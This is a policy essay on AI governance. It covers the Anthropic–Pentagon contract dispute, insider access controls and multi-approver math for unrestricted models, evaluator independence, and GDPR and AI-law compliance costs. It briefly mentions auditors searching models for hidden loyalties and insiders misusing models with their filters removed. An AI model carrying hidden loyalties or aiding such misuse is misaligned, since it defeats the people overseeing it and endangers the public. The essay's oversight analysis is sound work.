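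The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The argument from elections therefore supports ending the contract. It may also support keeping Claude out of systems that contractors build for the military, if officials sincerely doubt that it will work there. But it gives no reason for a company that sells software to the Food and Drug Administration to drop Claude.

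One supplier's refusal is also a weak check on a government that can go elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that four companies could each supply a model and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing an abusive use. The chance that all four refuse is 41% (0.8^4), so the government has a 59% chance of finding a willing supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei, although he runs a rival company, called the safeguards reported in that deal "safety theater".

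A law on surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind every supplier and agency, and elected representatives would write it, unlike the contract or the supply-chain label. Until Congress passes such a law, company terms are one of the few limits on these uses that go beyond existing law, and the appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for companies to insist on them. Anthropic made this point when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

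### Controls on a developer's own staff

Suppliers can refuse to sell AI to a government, but a developer's executives and engineers already have access to the models, sometimes without the filters that apply to customers. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups proposes limiting who may use unrestricted models, logging how those models are used, and requiring several people to approve the riskiest uses.

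Developers have good reasons to keep some models that refuse nothing. For example, testers need them to find out how much a model could help someone make a weapon. But these models would also help an insider with bad intentions. Developers can therefore limit access to particular people, purposes and periods, and can give a tester who studies hacking a model with only the hacking restrictions removed. These limits slow researchers down, especially those whose work crosses several dangerous fields.

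Background checks can miss a respected insider, such as the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Logs record what trusted people do, but someone has to read them. If 2,000 employees each make 200 requests a day, the company logs 400,000 requests a day. Twenty reviewers who each read 200 a day could check a random 1% of them. If a harmful project needed 300 requests, the reviewers would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99^300), but they would still have to recognise it as harmful.

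Random checks suit misuse that takes sustained work, while a single very dangerous action needs approval beforehand. Logs reveal confidential research and let managers watch their staff closely. People who appear in the logs should not be able to alter them, and there should also be limits on those who read them.

### Approval by several people

Suppose each approver refuses 5% of proper requests and approves 10% of abusive ones. If a request needs approval from all of k people who judge independently, they will refuse a fraction 1 − 0.95^k of proper requests and approve a fraction 0.1^k of abusive ones.

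| Rule | Proper requests refused | Abusive requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 10% |
| Two, both must agree | 9.75% | 1% |
| Three, all must agree | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Each extra approver stops fewer abusive requests than the last but blocks almost as many proper ones. In a year with 10,000 proper requests and ten abusive ones, adding a second approver blocks 475 more proper requests and stops 0.9 more abusive ones on average, or about 530 proper requests lost for each abuse prevented. Adding a third blocks another 451 and stops only 0.09 more, or about 5,000 lost for each abuse prevented. A third approver may still be worthwhile for an action that could help someone seize a country, but not for routine tests.

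Requiring approval from any two of three people leads to fewer wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals than relying on a single approver, though it takes up three people's time. It suits work in which wrongful refusals do serious damage, such as urgent security research. But it lets through 28 times as many abusive requests as requiring all three people to approve.

These figures hold only if the approvers are independent. Suppose that in 5% of abusive cases, all of them approve because they were given the same false account of the request or pressured by the same boss. Each person still passes 10% of abusive requests overall, so nobody's individual record looks worse. But two approvers now pass about 5.3% instead of 1%, and three pass about 5.0% instead of 0.1%. The third person adds almost no protection but is still one more person who might refuse a proper request. If the person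 making the request can dismiss all three, the share of abusive requests approved is probably higher than 5%.

In the Pentagon dispute, for example, the law used in the California case requires the defense secretary to consult officials, conclude in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Hegseth publicly called his decision final on 27 February, but the memo giving the reasons is dated 2 March. The officials who recommended the designation after his announcement worked for him, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would have agreed without it, whether or not the designation was justified. The department later admitted making procedural errors.

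A developer can make approvals more independent by choosing approvers from different departments, including at least one whom the requester cannot dismiss. Each should see the original request, not a colleague's summary, and record a decision before learning what the others decided. Independence is hardest to secure when the chief executive makes the request, because almost everyone in the company ultimately reports to them.

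### Strong models for courts, legislatures and auditors

Forethought also proposes sharing AI capability with institutions that check power. Auditors could use strong models to look for hidden loyalties in other models, and a legislature could use them to examine an agency's spending or a large set of documents it disclosed. Without comparable tools, these institutions might have a legal right to inspect an AI-run organisation but be unable to understand what they found. Sharing capability this way strengthens particular checks without publishing the model's weights, which would give the model to everyone.

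A legislature or court that gets its AI tools through an executive agency could lose them in a dispute it had no part in. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches. The agreement could have helped Congress and the courts oversee the executive, but the GSA is part of the executive. On the day of Trump's order, the GSA told federal agencies that its own AI service would suspend all Anthropic models. Separate budgets and contracts for each branch would cost more and duplicate some work, but they would keep one branch from controlling another's access.

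A second supplier would add protection, for the same reason it would protect a foreign customer from a cutoff. Every additional institution with access is another place from which information could leak, though institutions that use a hosted model need not hold the weights. Judges and legislators would need staff who can tell when the model is wrong, or they would rely on its developer instead of on the executive.

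### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator works alongside the staff and could see how a company uses a model before releasing it, whereas a periodic audit may come after the most important decisions. This arrangement addresses the weakness of internal approvals, provided the evaluators do not also come to answer to the chief executive.

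The White House accord of 29 September extended outside checking to other large developers, but its deadlines had not yet passed in early December, so there was little evidence of whether developers would keep their promises. Better evidence would be the evaluators' names, a list of the systems and logs they can see, and a published finding that embarrassed the company that gave them access.

Evaluators with full access learn trade secrets and security weaknesses, so companies will want to vet them and restrict what they publish. Those restrictions are partly justified, but a company could use them to suppress criticism. One compromise is to delay publishing details that would help attackers, while letting evaluators disclose immediately that they had found a serious problem or that the company had denied them access.

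Evaluators also need somewhere to report their concerns. A company's board may side with its management, and a government may want the use that worries the evaluator, as Anthropic believed in February. Evaluators who could report to both the executive and a legislative committee would be harder for either to silence. If each company hires and dismisses its own evaluators, they have a reason to avoid causing trouble. A common fund that paid them and assigned them to companies would weaken that incentive.

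## Compliance costs under the EU data protection law (GDPR) and in AI laws

Hiring an outside evaluator or writing a safety plan costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018, let economists study how rules with such costs affect competition. Recent AI laws exempt smaller developers from some duties to avoid burdening them disproportionately.

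### How a fixed cost favours large firms

Suppose, with invented figures, that complying with a legal duty costs every firm $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a firm with $10 million in sales, but 0.02% for a firm with $10 billion. If both firms had been earning a 10% profit margin, the small firm would now lose $1 million a year, while the large firm's profit would fall by 0.2%.

Few real duties cost every firm the same, because a large company has more data to protect and more products to check. If a duty costs $2 million plus 0.5% of revenue, a firm with $10 million in revenue pays 20.5% of its revenue and a firm with $10 billion pays 0.52%. The large firm still has a big advantage, but its bill is $52 million, so it may oppose the rule as strongly as its rivals do.

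Penalties can also be larger relative to revenue for small firms. The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The €20 million maximum applies to firms with revenue below €500 million, so a firm with a revenue of €10 million could in theory be fined twice its annual revenue. Regulators can set much lower fines. The French authority fined Google €100 million over cookies in December 2020, but fined the newspaper site lefigaro.fr only €50,000 in July 2021.

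A rule can also favour large firms by changing which suppliers customers choose. Under the GDPR, a website's operator may share legal responsibility for what its suppliers do with visitors' data. An operator who cannot judge whether a smaller supplier is safe may drop it and keep a well-known one, even if the smaller supplier complies with the law.

### Websites and their suppliers

Websites use other companies' technology to sell advertising, count visitors and show videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which of these suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. They visited each site through a connection that appeared to be in France and noted which outside companies' servers the browser contacted.

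The average website used 14.5 suppliers before the GDPR deadline and about two fewer a week later, a fall of roughly 15%. About three-quarters of the drop came within a couple of days of the deadline, so an unrelated trend is unlikely to explain it.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. They defined a firm's market share as its share of all links between websites and suppliers, not its share of revenue.

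| Type of supplier | Index before the deadline | One week after | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the overall increase in concentration. Among the remaining suppliers, the concentration index fell by 6%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration rose by about the same number of points whether or not websites had tools for asking visitors' consent, which suggests that the increase came from the websites' own choices rather than from visitors refusing smaller suppliers.

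By the end of 2018, websites used as many suppliers as before the GDPR, and overall concentration was back to its old level. Among the four largest supplier categories, only advertising remained more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret, because the number of suppliers per website had been growing by about 6% a year and might have ended 2018 higher without the GDPR. Regulators also imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have brought suppliers back because they stopped expecting punishment, in which case stricter enforcement could have made the increase in concentration last longer.

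*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller change in a larger sample. It followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using records collected by computers in California. Google's share across all its services rose about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Its share rose 1.4 points from 39.4% in analytics and 0.4 points from 27.1% in advertising, but fell 1.1 points in video and audio players.

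Peukert and colleagues found that concentration rose by 1.7%, about a tenth of the increase that Johnson and colleagues measured after one week. The studies are not directly comparable, because Peukert and colleagues mostly saw the pages that websites showed to Americans, and they estimated the change over six months after allowing for earlier trends. Google also lost some business, but less than its rivals did. The estimates suggest that the GDPR strengthened Google's position slightly and that most of its dominance predated the law.

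Even websites outside the EU that served no Europeans, and so did not have to follow the GDPR, began using fewer suppliers. Some may have found one version of their site cheaper than two, or expected similar laws at home. Peukert and colleagues are cautious about saying that the GDPR caused the changes, since its wide reach leaves few unaffected websites for comparison. But piracy sites, which had little reason to obey a privacy law, made no significant change, and this supports the GDPR explanation.

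*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, concludes from such studies that small and medium-sized firms are at a growing disadvantage. This conclusion is broader than the supplier studies support, because they did not measure prices or profits and did not cover small firms in other industries.

### Apps in Google's store

The largest estimate of harm comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third, or almost one million, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the GDPR took effect.

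In their explanation, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds its cost. The GDPR raises the cost and may lower the revenue, since apps need consent to use personal data for advertising. In a hypothetical example, an app that costs €8,000 to develop and is expected to earn €10,000 is worth launching, but not if the cost rises to €9,500 and the expected revenue falls to €9,000.

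How much users lose depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed, since with perfect prediction only apps that few people wanted would disappear. The combined use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45.3%, almost as much as the number of new apps. The number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. The missing apps would therefore have included many popular ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

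The apps that left mattered much less, because they accounted for an average of only 3.3% of total use. In a survey of 650 German developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had developed. The survey could not include developers who had already gone out of business.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the GDPR caused the departures. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must meet newer technical standards, and then carried out the first large removal of outdated apps in its store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps and saw no similar drop, with its store losing about 8% of its apps before the GDPR and 10% in the quarters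 afterwards.

Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as location or contacts, were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as other apps. That fits their explanation that the GDPR drove apps out, but Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. About 42% of apps from EU developers left within a year, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, so either the GDPR affected developers everywhere or something else drove much of the exit.

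The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's clean-up, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the decline began on both platforms in the second half of 2017, before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this early fall to developers preparing for the GDPR, which the EU had adopted in 2016. A maturing market with fewer unfilled niches could have produced the same pattern. The GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but the estimate of a one-third loss to consumers depends on attributing the whole 47.2% fall to it.

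### Smaller effects and uncounted benefits

Other studies found little change. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), from the research group behind the Oxford response, reports no large effect on how widely British Android apps shared data with outside trackers. Google and Facebook dominated tracking before and after the law. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhuo and co-authors that found no effect on how internet networks interconnect, although website suppliers account for only a modest part of that traffic.

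If apps went on sharing as much data as before, the GDPR may have left competition unharmed partly because many developers did not follow it. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of the research, finds that most but not all studies document harm to firms. It also finds some objective improvements in privacy and stresses that firms unaffected by the GDPR are hard to find.

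Most of these studies do not put a value on the benefits. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), estimates that the GDPR's duty to notify people of data breaches prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft in the EU. Companies received 82% of that benefit. The estimate leaves out every other part of the GDPR, so the total benefit could be much larger. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in showing that the law works, but its economic argument is sound. A company that protects its data badly does not bear all the resulting losses, so it will usually spend too little on protection unless the law requires more.

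App users also gained some privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the GDPR to 44% afterwards, although part of that decline continued an earlier trend. A rule that makes a market slightly more concentrated may still be worth having if it protects enough people.

### Who the AI laws cover

The GDPR's main duties apply to firms of any size. The laws on frontier AI instead use thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model or on the developer's revenue. The EU's AI Act sets some duties for every developer of a general-purpose model and stricter ones for developers of models with "systemic risk". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, combines thresholds for computing power and revenue.

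| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Relief for small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | Simpler ways to comply; fewer duties for most open-source models |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless they show that the model is not that risky | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | No exemption based on revenue |
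| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Main duties do not apply below the revenue threshold |

A revenue threshold largely solves the fixed-cost problem. A $2 million duty costs a firm above New York's limit at most 0.4% of its revenue, and a firm with sales of $10 million pays nothing. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A young company could spend billions of its investors' money on a frontier model before it has many customers, and so escape the main duties while its safety staff are least experienced.

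A computing threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a model rather than on the company's sales. If training uses 40% of an Nvidia H100 chip's top speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A start-up with modest revenue could afford that and would then face the EU's stricter duties. At the same rates, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, which far fewer companies can raise.

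The AI Act also regulates uses it considers high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and it does not exempt small suppliers from these rules. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A supplier can spread much of the cost only if it sells the same system to more than one customer. These estimates are of little use for frontier models, which need much more demanding tests.

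For many of its duties, the AI Act caps a small firm's fine at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of revenue, whereas the GDPR uses the higher.

### Legal duties to hire auditors

A law can also require developers to pay for an independent audit. California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit of developers whose models cost over $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit.

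An audit has a large fixed cost because the auditor has to learn how a developer's systems work, however few customers the developer has. A threshold that exempts small developers spares them this cost, but they may still lose sales. A bank choosing between a large company's audited model and an exempt start-up's unaudited one may prefer the audited model, much as websites kept Google when they dropped other suppliers. The start-up then has to pay for an audit the law does not require or lose the bank as a customer.

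The auditing business could also become concentrated. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy compliance suppliers more than doubled by the end of 2018, while concentration among those suppliers rose by 57%. That market was tiny, so the percentage is weak evidence about other industries. But few people can test a frontier model, and large developers could book most of their time. A law could reduce this problem by letting small developers share test results or use a publicly funded testing centre.

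### Side effects of a threshold

A threshold gives firms near it a reason not to grow. Suppose a developer earns a 10% profit and crossing the $500 million revenue threshold brings $2 million of new costs. It needs another $20 million of revenue to cover them, so it would make more profit at $499 million than at $510 million. It might delay a contract or sell part of the business. A developer near a computing threshold might stop training early and let the finished model spend longer on each answer, which can improve results without adding to the computing used in training.

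Such behaviour is unlikely among the largest developers, which are far above any of these thresholds. It matters more for companies that might challenge them. Lawmakers could phase the duties in as revenue grows or use average revenue over several years. They could also agree on common definitions, since New York, Illinois (through its SB 315) and the EU can each set a different threshold, and a company near several of them has to track them all.

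Exempt companies may still bear some of the cost if they build on a covered model. The price increase is probably small. If a developer with 10,000 business customers passes on the whole $2 million, each pays $200 a year. Delays and new contract terms could be a greater burden. A developer might release a model later in Europe while it completes its tests, or ask customers for records of how they use it. A start-up with one product and no lawyer would find either harder to handle than a bank would. The AI Act partly offsets these burdens by requiring developers to give customers technical information about the model, which helps them meet their own duties.

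Computing thresholds also become outdated, in two opposite ways. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $14 million training run will cost $3.5 million in four years, and the EU's stricter duties will apply to much smaller companies. But better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today will take 5 × 10^25 in three years, which is half of New York's threshold, although the model would be no less dangerous.

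Raising the threshold would relieve small companies but exempt more of the capable models. Adding a revenue test, as New York does, spares small companies but does not protect the public from what they build. A threshold based on tested abilities would track danger more closely, but a developer would have to pay for the tests before knowing whether the law applied. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. These powers let the Commission correct an outdated number quickly, but they make it harder for a company near the threshold to predict what its next model will cost.
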